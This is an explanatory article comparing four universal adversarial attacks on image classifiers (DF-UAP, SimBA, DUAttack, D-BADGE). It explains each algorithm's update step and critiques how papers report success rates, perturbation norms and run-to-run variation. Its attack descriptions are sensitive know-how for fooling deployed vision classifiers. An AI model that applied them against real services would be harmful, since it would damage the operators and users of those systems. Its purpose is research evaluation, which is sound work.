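# Comparing universal adversarial attacks by success rate, perturbation l2-norm, number of updates and time

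## Universal perturbations and one comparison of four attacks

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed pattern of small changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most images it is added to. Researchers described such patterns in 2016 and have since published many attacks, which are algorithms for computing them. Papers usually support a new attack with a table of results drawn from four measures: the share of images on which the perturbation succeeds, its size, the number of times the algorithm updated it, and the computation time. Few papers report all four. *Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) reports them for four attacks, including its own, D-BADGE.

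### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". It receives the image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which use a long series of arithmetic operations to compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. Training on labelled examples sets the many constants in those operations.

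An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label, and the surfaces between regions are its decision boundaries. An adversarial example is an image that someone has moved across a boundary with a change too small to alter what a person sees in it. For example, the picture still shows a frog, but the classifier labels it "bird". In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) infer that natural images tend to lie close to these boundaries, because seemingly every classifier of natural images can be attacked by someone who knows its inner workings.

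Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure, and the literature mostly uses two. The l2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all values. The l∞-norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, a perturbation that changes the three values of a toy image by +3, −4 and +12 has an l2-norm of √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 and an l∞-norm of 12. The perturbations (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10) both have an l∞-norm of 10, but their l2-norms are 10 and about 17.3. Two attacks can therefore obey the same l∞ limit and still produce perturbations with quite different l2-norms, as happened in the D-BADGE study.

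A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. All four attacks in the comparison are untargeted.

### The 2016 formulation

The early attacks were image-specific: for every new image the attacker had to run a new computation, with the classifier at hand. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one perturbation could serve for all natural images. Write x for an image, k(x) for the label that the classifier gives it, and v for the perturbation. They look for a v that meets two conditions:

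1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
2. for an image x drawn at random, the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) is at least 1 − δ

Here ‖v‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, ξ is the limit on that size, and δ is the largest share of images on which the attack may fail. With δ = 0.2, the perturbation must change the label of at least 80% of images. The second condition compares the new label with the classifier's label for the unperturbed image, whether or not that label was correct. Later papers count success in other ways.

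The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ξ set to 2,000 for the l2-norm and 10 for the l∞-norm. The average validation image has an l2-norm of about 50,000 and an l∞-norm of about 250, so either limit allows a perturbation roughly 4% as large as the image. Under the l∞ limit, perturbations computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks the perturbation was for. None of the validation images were used to compute the perturbations. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, or one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of the labels that the network GoogLeNet gave.

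Most images received one of a few wrong, "dominant" labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suppose occupy large regions of the image space. D-BADGE shows the same tendency on smaller images. In one plot from Yu and colleagues, its perturbation pushes the network's predictions towards "frog".

The two conditions do not require the smallest perturbation that works. The 2016 algorithm stops at the first perturbation it finds that is within the limit and changes enough labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say explicitly that they did not seek a minimum. Processing the training images in a different order leads to a different, equally valid perturbation. The researcher chooses the norm limit before the attack starts, while the l2-norm in a results table is an outcome of the attack, and no attack under an l∞ limit is designed to keep it low.

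*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) introduces a newer attack, DM-UAP, and still scores it by the fooling ratio, the share of ImageNet validation images whose label changes.

### What the attacker can observe

The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and attacks differ in how much the attacker can learn about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which give, for each value in the image, how much a class score would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. From these 3,072 numbers, the attacker knows at once which way to change each value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images, each of which is called a query, and read the outputs.

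Some services return a confidence score with each label, as Google Cloud Vision did when Guo and colleagues attacked it at a price of $1.50 per thousand queries. An attack that uses these scores is score-based. If the attacker receives only the top label, the attack is decision-based. *ADBA* (2024), which proposes an image-specific decision-based attack, also calls score-based attacks "soft-label" and decision-based attacks "hard-label". Both pairs of terms are common.

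In practice, an attacker learns much more from scores than from labels alone. Suppose a small change lowers the score for "frog" from 0.91 to 0.90. An attacker who can read the score learns that the change helps the attack, but one who sees only the label, which is still "frog", learns nothing. Nearly every small change to a single image leaves the label the same. Decision-based attacks on single images therefore tend to need many queries, as *ADBA* notes.

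The attacker can also get around the problem by computing a perturbation on their own model and hoping that it works on the victim model. It often does to some extent. In the 2016 experiments, a perturbation computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the five other networks. But success usually drops in the transfer, and the four attacks in the D-BADGE comparison work directly on the victim model instead.

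### One update of each attack

All four attacks start from some perturbation, often all zeros, and change it step by step. Each change is an update, and the attacks differ greatly in what one update involves.

**DF-UAP** is the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The letters DF stand for DeepFool, the procedure at its core, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had designed to find the smallest change that moves a single image across a decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, the answer is a formula. Let a two-class classifier return one label when f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative. The shortest way across runs at right angles to the boundary, and the step is

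r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the l2-norm of w. With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and an image at (4, 2), f(x) is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the step is (−1.2, −1.6). It has length 2 and lands exactly on the boundary.

A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates them repeatedly. At each point, it uses the gradient to build a linear approximation of the network and takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact. It repeats this until the label changes. With ten classes, it estimates the distance to each of the nine boundaries with other classes and moves toward the nearest. Because this procedure can end on the boundary itself, DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to move the image across. The method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but in practice its steps are very short.

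DF-UAP takes the next training image, adds the current universal perturbation v and checks the predicted label. If the label differs from the one for the clean image, the algorithm moves on without an update. Otherwise DeepFool computes the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image over a decision boundary, and the algorithm adds this change to v. If v exceeds the norm limit, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest perturbation within the limit. Under an l∞ limit of 10, this means setting every value above 10 to 10 and every value below −10 to −10. The algorithm passes through the training images several times because the projection can undo part of a step, and a step that works for one image can stop v from working on an earlier one. It ends when v changes the labels of the desired share of the training images.

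**SimBA** (Simple Black-box Attack), by Guo and colleagues, is an image-specific, score-based attack. It uses a list of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. In the simplest list, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel; another list consists of smooth wave patterns spread over the whole image. For each update, SimBA picks an unused direction at random, adds a small multiple ε of it to the image and queries the victim model. If the score of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. If not, it subtracts the same amount instead and queries again. If neither change lowers the score, it discards the direction. SimBA stops as soon as the label changes.

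The reasoning is that an image close to a boundary does not need a carefully chosen direction. Guo and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 and found that 73% of the single-value directions and 98% of the smooth wave patterns lowered the correct class's score with one sign or the other. Because the directions are at right angles, no step cancels another and the squared step lengths add up, so the l2-norm after T accepted steps of size ε is √T · ε. With their step size of 0.2, a hundred accepted steps give a norm of 2. By their count, an update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average.

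**DUAttack** is universal and decision-based. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) took SimBA's idea of trying a step with both signs and replaced the score of one image with a count over many images. Each step is a diagonal stripe. DUAttack starts from a square grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then shifts the columns sideways by a random amount, so the diagonal moves and wraps around the edge. It applies the stripe to one colour channel at a time, so each step changes 32 values in a 32-by-32 image. Wu and colleagues chose stripes because the first layers of image networks respond strongly to them.

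DUAttack adds 0.9 times a running record of its earlier steps to the stripe, so that successive updates do not keep cancelling each other. It then forms two candidates, the current perturbation plus this combined step and the current perturbation minus it, and scales each back to the norm limit. It adds each candidate in turn to a batch of images, counts how many labels change, and keeps the candidate with the higher count. It keeps one of the two even when both change fewer labels than the current perturbation, whereas SimBA would reject such a step.

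The choice of step seems to affect the fooling rate a good deal. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of proposing a step on a handwritten-digit model hosted on Microsoft Azure, keeping the perturbation norms similar. Stripes with the running record reached a fooling rate of 83.08%, compared with 68.36% for an evolution strategy and 44.88% for random sampling.

**D-BADGE** is universal and decision-based too, but it has no fixed stock of patterns. It draws a completely random direction u, a slight change to every value at once, and tries it with both signs. Let A(v) be the share of images in a batch that the victim model still labels correctly after someone adds v. One update measures A(v + u) and A(v − u) and forms the difference

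g = [A(v − u) − A(v + u)] / γ

with γ a constant. Suppose the batch holds 256 images and the model still gets 140 of them right with v + u but 148 with v − u. The difference is 8/256, or about 0.03, and g is positive, so the perturbation should move towards u. Had the counts been the other way round, it would move away from u by the same amount. The product g · u thus stands in for the gradient that a decision-based attacker cannot compute. The statistician James Spall published this way of estimating a gradient in 1992 under the name simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA.

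In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the best one, so any single estimate is poor. D-BADGE therefore passes the estimates to Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. Adam keeps running averages of recent estimates and of their squares, and sets the step from the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second. Over many updates, the useful directions add up and the noise largely averages out. After each step, the algorithm brings the perturbation back to the norm limit. In tests of five optimisation rules, with 20 runs each, SPSA with Adam gave the highest and most stable success rate.

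Batches make bare labels usable because 256 images together give a graded score, whereas one image gives only a yes or a no. Yu and colleagues tested this on an early form of D-BADGE by changing the batch size while holding the number of updates near 200,000. The attack succeeded on 11.49% of images with one image per batch, 72.45% with 32, 80.38% with 256, and 82.19% with 512. They also let the attack read the victim's scores to measure how much it loses without them. The best result was 78.39% with scores and 79.76% with labels alone, so for this attack the missing scores hardly mattered once the batch was large enough.

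### The comparison

Yu and colleagues posted their preprint on 9 March 2023 and a heavily revised version on 14 August 2023. The journal version, *D-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2024), appeared in *IEEE Access*. It shortens the attack's name and reworks the abstract but repeats the main claim of a higher success rate in less training time. The figures in the table below come from the August 2023 preprint, not the journal version.

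The results changed between the March and August versions. The March table covers three attacks and omits DUAttack, and the text describes D-BADGE as the first attempt at a decision-based universal perturbation, although Wu and colleagues had made the same claim for DUAttack in 2020. In March, D-BADGE compared the current perturbation with only one altered copy, not with two of opposite sign. On the network ResNet18, it reached a success rate of 79.76% after 312,000 updates and 7,893 seconds, more than five percentage points below DUAttack's rate when it was added to the comparison. With the two-sided rule introduced in the August version, D-BADGE moved narrowly ahead of DUAttack. The rows for DF-UAP and SimBA did not change.

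The experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The universal attacks compute their perturbation on the training images, and Yu and colleagues measure its success on the test images. SimBA is image-specific, so it doesn't use the training images and computes a separate perturbation for every test image. All attacks work under an l∞ limit of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The experiments cover five victim models and ran on one graphics card from Nvidia's RTX 3090 line. The group's code page, AIRLABkhu's *D-BADGE*, has separate settings for the norm limit, batch size, step size and amount of random noise, so others can vary them one by one.

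Yu and colleagues define the four metrics as follows. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of misclassified adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. The l2-norm is the distance between the original image and the adversarial one, and measures the overall distortion. The number of updates is how many times the attack changes the perturbation to reach a certain success rate. Time, which they call fooling time, is how long a method takes to produce adversarial examples for the whole test set. A universal attack only has to compute one perturbation in this time, while SimBA has to compute all 10,000 perturbations.

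For ResNet18, a common mid-sized network that labels 95.48% of the unaltered test images correctly, the results are these:

| Attack | Access | Perturbation | Updates | Time (seconds) | l2-norm | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | white-box | universal | 442,000 | 91,945 | 338.45 | 73.99% |
| SimBA | score-based | image-specific | 19.1 million | 120,206 | 393.52 | 78.25% |
| DUAttack | decision-based | universal | 156,000 | 28,852 | 541.77 | 85.10% |
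| D-BADGE | decision-based | universal | 156,000 | 6,541 | 409.05 | 85.88% |

D-BADGE has the highest success rate and the shortest time, and it ties with DUAttack for the fewest updates. It finished in under two hours, compared with eight for DUAttack, more than 25 for DF-UAP and more than 33 for SimBA. This speed advantage is far too large to be an accident of one run. Its lead over DUAttack in success rate could be, because it is only 0.78 percentage points and D-BADGE's own results vary by more than that. In the supplement to the August version, which tests different norm limits, D-BADGE scores 86.96% on ResNet18 at the same limit of 10, which is 1.08 points above its entry in the main table.

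DF-UAP is the only attack with full access to the victim model, yet it has the lowest success rate, partly because it is the original algorithm from 2016. White-box attacks have improved since then. On ImageNet, for instance, DM-UAP outperformed several methods newer than DF-UAP on all five networks. The DF-UAP row is therefore a historical baseline and does not show the most that an attacker with gradients can achieve. Wu and colleagues had also found DF-UAP weaker than DUAttack, a decision-based attack. With 500 ImageNet images to compute from and almost equal l2-norms, DUAttack changed the labels of 77.36% of images on VGG16, against 57.78% for DF-UAP.

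SimBA can tailor a perturbation to each image, which is easier than finding one that works on all of them, but it has to do this 10,000 times. Its 19.1 million updates and 120,206 seconds make sense only as totals across the test set. Attacking a single image would take a tiny fraction of either.

The ranking also depends on the victim model. In the March version, SimBA had a success rate of 49.44% on VGG19, compared with 45.54% for D-BADGE and 29.36% for DF-UAP. SimBA's perturbation was also much smaller than D-BADGE's, with an l2-norm of 248.84 against 415.57. The improved D-BADGE does better on VGG19, but this network is still the hardest of the five to attack in the supplement's test of norm limits. At a limit of 10, the success rate is 68.94% on VGG19 and above 85% on each of the other four.

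D-BADGE leads every column except the l2-norm. Its perturbation on ResNet18 is about 21% larger than DF-UAP's, and DUAttack's is about 60% larger, although all of them are within the same l∞ limit. In the March version, Yu and colleagues treat the larger norm as a sign of "better learnability", arguing that weaker perturbations generally succeed less often. But by the same reasoning, some of the 12-point gap between D-BADGE and DF-UAP may come from size alone, and the table doesn't show how much.

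## Attack success rate: what is counted, and over which images

Most papers on universal attacks report the attack success rate as their main result, and Yu and colleagues make it their primary metric. The rate is a fraction, but papers differ on both what counts as a successful attack on an image and which images to include in the total. The choice makes little difference with an accurate classifier but can change the rate by almost twenty percentage points with a weak one.

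### Four definitions

Let N be the number of test images and y the true label of an image x. As before, k(x) is the classifier's label for x and v is the perturbation. The symbol # means the number of test images that meet a condition.

The oldest definition for universal attacks is the fooling ratio of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which counts changed labels over all images:

label-changed rate = #{k(x + v) ≠ k(x)} / N

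An attacker can compute this success rate on any unlabelled photographs. However, it counts every change in the predicted label as a success, even from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

For DUAttack, Wu and colleagues consider only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

error rate among correct images = #{k(x) = y and k(x + v) ≠ y} / #{k(x) = y}

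Counting only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack gives a closer measure of the damage, since the attack can't cause an error that was already there. But the denominator then depends on the victim model, so the rates for two classifiers tested on the same 10,000 images are computed over different subsets of them.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark for image-specific attacks that use gradients, count every misclassified image over the whole test set:

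all-errors rate = #{k(x + v) ≠ y} / N

Robust accuracy, the accuracy a model keeps under attack, is one minus this success rate. At a norm limit of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy, so an attack that leaves every image unchanged has a success rate equal to the model's ordinary error rate.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the image ends up in the target class t. Wu and colleagues leave out images that the classifier already assigns to t:

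targeted success rate = #{k(x) ≠ t and k(x + v) = t} / #{k(x) ≠ t}

Yu and colleagues use a simpler "target accuracy", the share of all adversarial examples that the model assigns to t. Against ResNet18, the targeted form of D-BADGE averages 70.03% over the ten possible targets, but it reaches only 10.02% when the target is "deer". One in ten CIFAR-10 test images shows a deer, so an attack with no effect would also score about 10%. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the result for "deer" would probably be close to zero. Three more of Yu and colleagues' results, for other networks and targets, lie between 9.7% and 10.1%.

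### One perturbation, three success rates

Suppose a classifier labels 6,245 of 10,000 test images correctly. This is the accuracy of ViT-T, a small vision transformer and the least accurate victim in the D-BADGE study. The other counts in this example are invented. A perturbation has the following effects:

| Label before | Label after | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2,245 |
| right | wrong | 4,000 |
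| wrong | same wrong label | 2,255 |
| wrong | different wrong label | 1,200 |
| wrong | right | 300 |

The label changes for 4,000 + 1,200 + 300 = 5,500 images, a label-changed rate of 55.0%. Of the 6,245 images classified correctly before the attack, 4,000 are now wrong, or 64.1%. After the attack, 4,000 + 2,255 + 1,200 = 7,455 images are misclassified, so the all-errors rate is 74.6%.

Each of the two rates over the whole test set is a weighted average of the 64.1% for images the classifier originally got right and some other rate for images it got wrong. The weight on the second rate is the classifier's ordinary error rate, so no two of the three rates can differ by more than that. The error rate is 4.52 points for ResNet18 and 37.55 for ViT-T.

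The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. A second perturbation might change 3,900 of the correct labels and 2,500 of the wrong ones. Its error rate among correctly classified images would be 62.4%, lower than the first perturbation's 64.1%, but its label-changed rate would be 64.0%, nine points higher than the first's.

Some papers report only the accuracy before and after the attack, which in the example falls from 62.45% to 25.45%. The all-errors rate is 100% minus the accuracy after the attack, or 74.55%. The 37-point drop does not determine either of the other two rates, because it is the net result of 4,000 labels becoming wrong and 300 becoming right.

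Yu and colleagues count "changed decisions" over all adversarial examples, so D-BADGE's success rates measure the share of images whose predicted label changes, and "misclassified" describes those images only loosely. Their results for weak classifiers fit this reading. SimBA scores 23.36% on ViT-T, but ViT-T misclassifies 37.55% of the images with no attack at all, and SimBA would not be expected to correct those errors. This rules out counting every image misclassified after the attack, though the numbers alone would also fit a rate computed only over images the classifier originally got right.

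### Random noise and the practical ceiling

Random noise can change some labels without any optimisation. Yu and colleagues drew five random noise patterns, scaled them to the same l2-norm as the optimised perturbations and added them to the test images. The noise had a success rate of 10.53% on ResNet18, 10.13% on VGG19, 7.02% on ViT-T and 10.98% on Swin-T, another transformer. The rate was 24.11% on MobileNet v2, a compact network designed for phones.

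D-BADGE has its highest success rate on MobileNet v2, at 88.06%, compared with 85.88% on ResNet18. But its success rate exceeds the noise baseline by about 64 points on MobileNet v2 and 75 on ResNet18. Part of the high rate on MobileNet v2 seems to reflect the network's sensitivity to almost any disturbance.

The baseline matters even more for low success rates, such as those of perturbations made for one network and used on another. When Yu and colleagues added the perturbation for ViT-T to images given to MobileNet v2, it succeeded on 3.80% of them. This is far below the rate for noise, although the perturbation has about the same l2-norm as the one made for MobileNet v2. Without the baseline, 3.80% would look like weak but real transfer. The average success rate over all transfers between convolutional networks and transformers, in both directions, is about 10.9%, roughly the same as for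 noise on most of the attacked networks.

A success rate of 100% is not always a realistic maximum. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, tested an early decision-based universal attack on CIFAR-10 and described a success rate of 90% as optimal, reasoning that a classifier reduced to guessing among ten classes still returns the original label one time in ten. The maximum is also 90% if a perturbation sends every image to one class, because images already in that class keep their label. With K equally common classes, the maximum is 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

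This ceiling is only a practical one. A perturbation that turned every frog into a bird, every bird into a truck, and so on through the classes would change all the labels. Hogan and Kailkhura report reaching 100% with larger perturbations, and D-BADGE reaches 90.87% on ResNeXt29 when Yu and colleagues raise the l∞ limit from 10 to 13. Still, results on CIFAR-10 tend to cluster just below 90%, which makes it hard to tell strong attacks apart. On ResNet18, D-BADGE and DUAttack are both within five points of the ceiling and less than one point from each other. On ViT-T, where neither comes near the ceiling, D-BADGE scores 57.67% and DUAttack 36.19%.

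A dominant label can account for so many predictions that the result is close to the one-class case. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, computed an untargeted perturbation for the ImageNet network VGG16 that changed 97.4% of labels. The network then classified 90.1% of all images as "brain coral". They doubt the earlier explanation that such dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. If brain coral did, random noise should also often move images into that class, but a noise pattern that changed 42.7% of labels moved only 50 of 50,000 images there. The dominant label also changed when they computed the perturbation from images of a different single class.

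Their explanation is that the network responds mainly to the perturbation. The network gives its highest scores to nearly the same classes for the perturbation alone as it does, on average, for perturbed images. The success rate therefore depends on the make-up of the test set. If a perturbation makes the network classify every image as "frog" and frogs make up 20% of the test images instead of 10%, the highest possible success rate falls from 90% to 80%.

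### Why the test images must be new

An attack computes its universal perturbation from a particular set of images. Calling the perturbation universal is a claim about other images, so the success rate has to be measured on a separate test set. For DF-UAP, the researcher partly chooses the success rate on the images used to compute the perturbation, because the algorithm stops once it has changed the desired share of their labels.

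The difference between the two rates depends on how many images are used to compute the perturbation. With 10,000 images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the rate on new images was at most 2.4 percentage points lower than the rate on the images used to compute it, and in a few cases slightly higher, across six networks and two norms.

A perturbation computed from fewer images can succeed much less often on new ones. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* compares perturbations computed from 10,000 and from 500 ImageNet images, always testing on the same 50,000 validation images. On ResNet152, using the smaller set lowered the success rate of SPGD, a simple gradient attack used as the baseline, from 90.33% to 18.87%, but lowered that of DM-UAP only from 92.90% to 83.92%. DUAttack also seems to need few images. Wu and colleagues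 report that a perturbation computed from 32 images changed the labels VGG16 gave to more than half of 10,000 new images. Testing only on the images used to compute the perturbation could miss these differences, which matter most to someone using a universal attack.

SimBA is an exception: as an image-specific attack, it makes no claim about new images.

Researchers can also fit an attack's settings to the test images, for example by trying many step sizes and keeping the one with the best test result. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, avoided this for several settings by choosing them on 1,000 images from the ImageNet training set.

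Evaluations that use separate images can still differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that transfer a perturbation from a substitute model to an unknown victim. In nearly all the earlier papers they list, the two models shared training data and class labels, which a real attacker might not have. They argue that this inflates the measured success. To avoid this, they collected about two million images from the web and trained their own substitutes on subsets of them. With substitutes that only distinguished one class from everything else, their best perturbation generator lowered the victims' accuracy by an average of 20.51 points.

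D-BADGE needs no substitute model, but its success rates also apply to an attacker with very suitable data, because the attacker uses the CIFAR-10 training set, the standard source of training images for the victim models.

### Sampling error and paired tests

An attack's success rate on N randomly drawn images estimates its success rate p on all images of that kind, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For D-BADGE on ResNet18, with p near 0.86 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points. Hogan and Kailkhura used 1,000 images, which gives about 0.95 points at a success rate of 90%.

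When the sample is very small, an attack's success rate can appear to improve by chance. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) refine a perturbation over 64 generations of an evolutionary algorithm. They report that its misclassification score rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469 and treat this as greater effectiveness. The algorithm scores each generation on a batch of 64 images, so the rise is from 33 images to 35. The standard error of each score is about six percentage points, and the batch changes every four generations. Their figures support a more modest claim, that the perturbation became much smaller without an obvious loss of success.

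D-BADGE leads DUAttack by 0.78 points on ResNet18. If the two rates came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.35² + 0.36²), or about 0.50 points. The lead would then be about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two.

The samples are not independent, though, because both attacks were tested on the same 10,000 images. Almost any universal perturbation fails on some of these images, which lowers both success rates. Only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails help to show which attack is better. Let b be the number of images on which only the first attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the second does. If the two perturbations are equally good, b − c should be near zero, with a standard error of about √(b + c). This paired comparison is called McNemar's test.

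For D-BADGE and DUAttack, b − c is 78, but Yu and colleagues do not publish b or c. If the two attacks failed independently, they would share about 210 failures, b + c would be about 2,480, and the lead would again be 1.6 standard errors. If they shared 1,000 failures, b would be 490, c would be 412, and the same lead would be 2.6 standard errors. Anyone with both lists of predicted labels can run this test in seconds.

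Two perturbations can fail on largely the same images. Zhang and colleagues ran one attack on VGG16 five times and recorded which of 50,000 images kept their label. The first perturbation failed on 1,438 images and the fourth on 1,307, and both failed on 1,056. If the failures were unrelated, they would have shared about 38 images. The difference of 131 between the two failure counts is 2.5 standard errors in a test that treats the samples as independent, and 5.2 in a paired test.

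So the paired test correctly finds a clear difference between two perturbations from the same attack, but this doesn't show that one attack is better than another. Comparing attacks also requires knowing how much each one's results vary from run to run.

### Variation between runs

Each run of D-BADGE draws new random directions and ends with a different perturbation. In a comparison of loss functions on ResNet18, Yu and colleagues report a success rate of 87.22% with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. If DUAttack varies as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.41 points from variation between runs alone. Adding the sampling error for independent samples brings this to about 0.65 points, so the lead of 0.78 points is only 1.2 times the combined error. A larger test set would reduce the sampling error, but reducing the variation between runs requires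 repeating the attack and averaging the results.

The results on the other four victim networks are better evidence that D-BADGE is stronger than DUAttack. D-BADGE leads on all five networks, by 3.93 points on VGG19, 5.57 on MobileNet v2, 21.48 on ViT-T and 23.04 on Swin-T. Variation of the size seen on ResNet18 could not produce these gaps.

However, a standard deviation measured in one setting may not hold in another. When Yu and colleagues gave D-BADGE the victim's scores but kept the loss function designed for labels alone, the standard deviation rose from 0.29 to 2.99 points. The standard deviation also doesn't account for differences between experiments. D-BADGE's 85.88% on ResNet18 in the main comparison is more than four standard deviations below 87.22%, so the two experiments probably differed in some setting, such as the number of updates. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues report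 success rates of 63.53%, 65.37% and 68.94% for D-BADGE on VGG19 under an l∞ limit of 10. The gap between the lowest and highest of these is larger than the gap between D-BADGE and DUAttack on that network.

Lee and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five runs for their own attack, PSP-UAP, and two older ones, AT-UAP and TRM-UAP, but only a single figure for each of the other attacks they compare. The standard deviations range from 0.04 to 2.55 points, depending on the attack, the network used to compute the perturbation and the victim network. Some attacks differ by similar amounts. For example, with perturbations computed on GoogLeNet and tested on VGG16, TRM-UAP scores 79.66% ± 0.95 and PSP-UAP 78.43% ± 0.73.

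### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers on universal attacks have not settled on one way of reporting success:

| Paper | What it counts | Norm limit | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* | changed labels, all images | l∞, 10/255 | none reported |
| Lee and colleagues | changed labels, all images | l∞, 10/255; also 8/255 and 16/255 | mean and standard deviation of five |
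| Wang and colleagues | accuracy before and after | penalty on the l2-norm above a falling threshold | none reported |

The fractions apply to pixel values rescaled to 0–1, so 10/255 is the same limit as the 10 in the D-BADGE study. Counting changed labels under this limit is the closest thing to a standard, and both the count and the limit go back to the 2016 paper. Li, Liao and colleagues also count changed labels under an l∞ limit in *Boosting Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, but their attack keeps several perturbations and uses a small neural network to choose one for each image. Its success rate is for the whole set, so comparing it with the rate of a single perturbation would be unfair to the single perturbation.

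Targeted attacks often allow larger perturbations. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) provides targeted universal perturbations with l∞ limits of 16/255 and 32/255. Its tables give the victim's accuracy on unperturbed images next to the attack success rate. For a ResNet-18 on Caltech-101, for example, the accuracy is 91.42% and the attack success rate is 89.64%. Reporting both is useful because the error rate on unperturbed images limits how much the success rate of an untargeted attack can vary with the definition of success.

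Wang and colleagues report accuracies, which have to be converted to success rates. Their perturbation lowers GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 40.6%. The all-errors rate is thus 59.4%, but GoogLeNet already mislabelled 30.2% of the images before the attack. Of the images it first labelled correctly, it now mislabels at least 41.8%, and more if the perturbation also corrected some wrong labels. The same perturbation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy even more, by 45.2 points, although Wang and colleagues computed it on GoogLeNet alone. They interpret this as strong transfer, but without a noise baseline it could also mean that ResNet-50 is easier to disturb.

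Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that inconsistent models and metrics make comparisons across papers unreliable. Attack names are also inconsistent. The D-BADGE study uses "DF-UAP" for the 2016 algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues and the DM-UAP paper use it for a later and much stronger attack. The DM-UAP paper's table of white-box results on five ImageNet networks lists the 2016 algorithm as "UAP", with an average of 82.46%, and the later attack as "DF-UAP", with an average of 92.89%.

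Two papers can report different success rates for the same attack even when they use the same definition, limit and victim networks. In the same table, DM-UAP averages 95.92% and the next best attack, SGA, averages 94.98%. The SGA figures come from the DM-UAP paper's own run of SGA's official code, while most of the other baselines are copied from earlier papers. Lee and colleagues report higher white-box results for SGA on all five of these networks. On ResNet152, for example, their figure is 94.04%, compared with 92.86% in the DM-UAP table. Their five figures average 95.93%, slightly above DM-UAP's 95.92%.

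## The l2-norm: how large the perturbation is

A high success rate is less impressive if the attack needed a large perturbation to reach it. Yu and colleagues therefore report an l2-norm beside every success rate, with an arrow to show that lower is better. The l2-norm depends on the image size, the pixel scale and the stage at which the researcher measures it, as well as on the attack. It is also a weaker guide to how visible the perturbation is than many researchers assume.

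### What an l∞ limit allows

The l2-norm of a perturbation v with values v₁ to v_d is √(v₁² + … + v_d²), where d is width × height × 3 for a colour image. Under an l∞ limit of ε, no square can exceed ε², so the sum cannot exceed d · ε². Taking the square root gives

‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ε

The two sides are equal only if every value is either +ε or −ε. The l2-norm is also at least as large as the largest single change, because the square of that change is one of the terms in the sum.

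For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.43, so an l∞ limit of 10 allows an l2-norm of at most 554.26. The norms in the D-BADGE comparison are the following shares of that maximum:

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG19 | MobileNet v2 | ViT-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | 61% | 69% | 50% | 66% | 57% |
| SimBA | 71% | 45% | 74% | 21% | 16% |
| DUAttack | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
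| D-BADGE | 74% | 77% | 72% | 73% | 77% |

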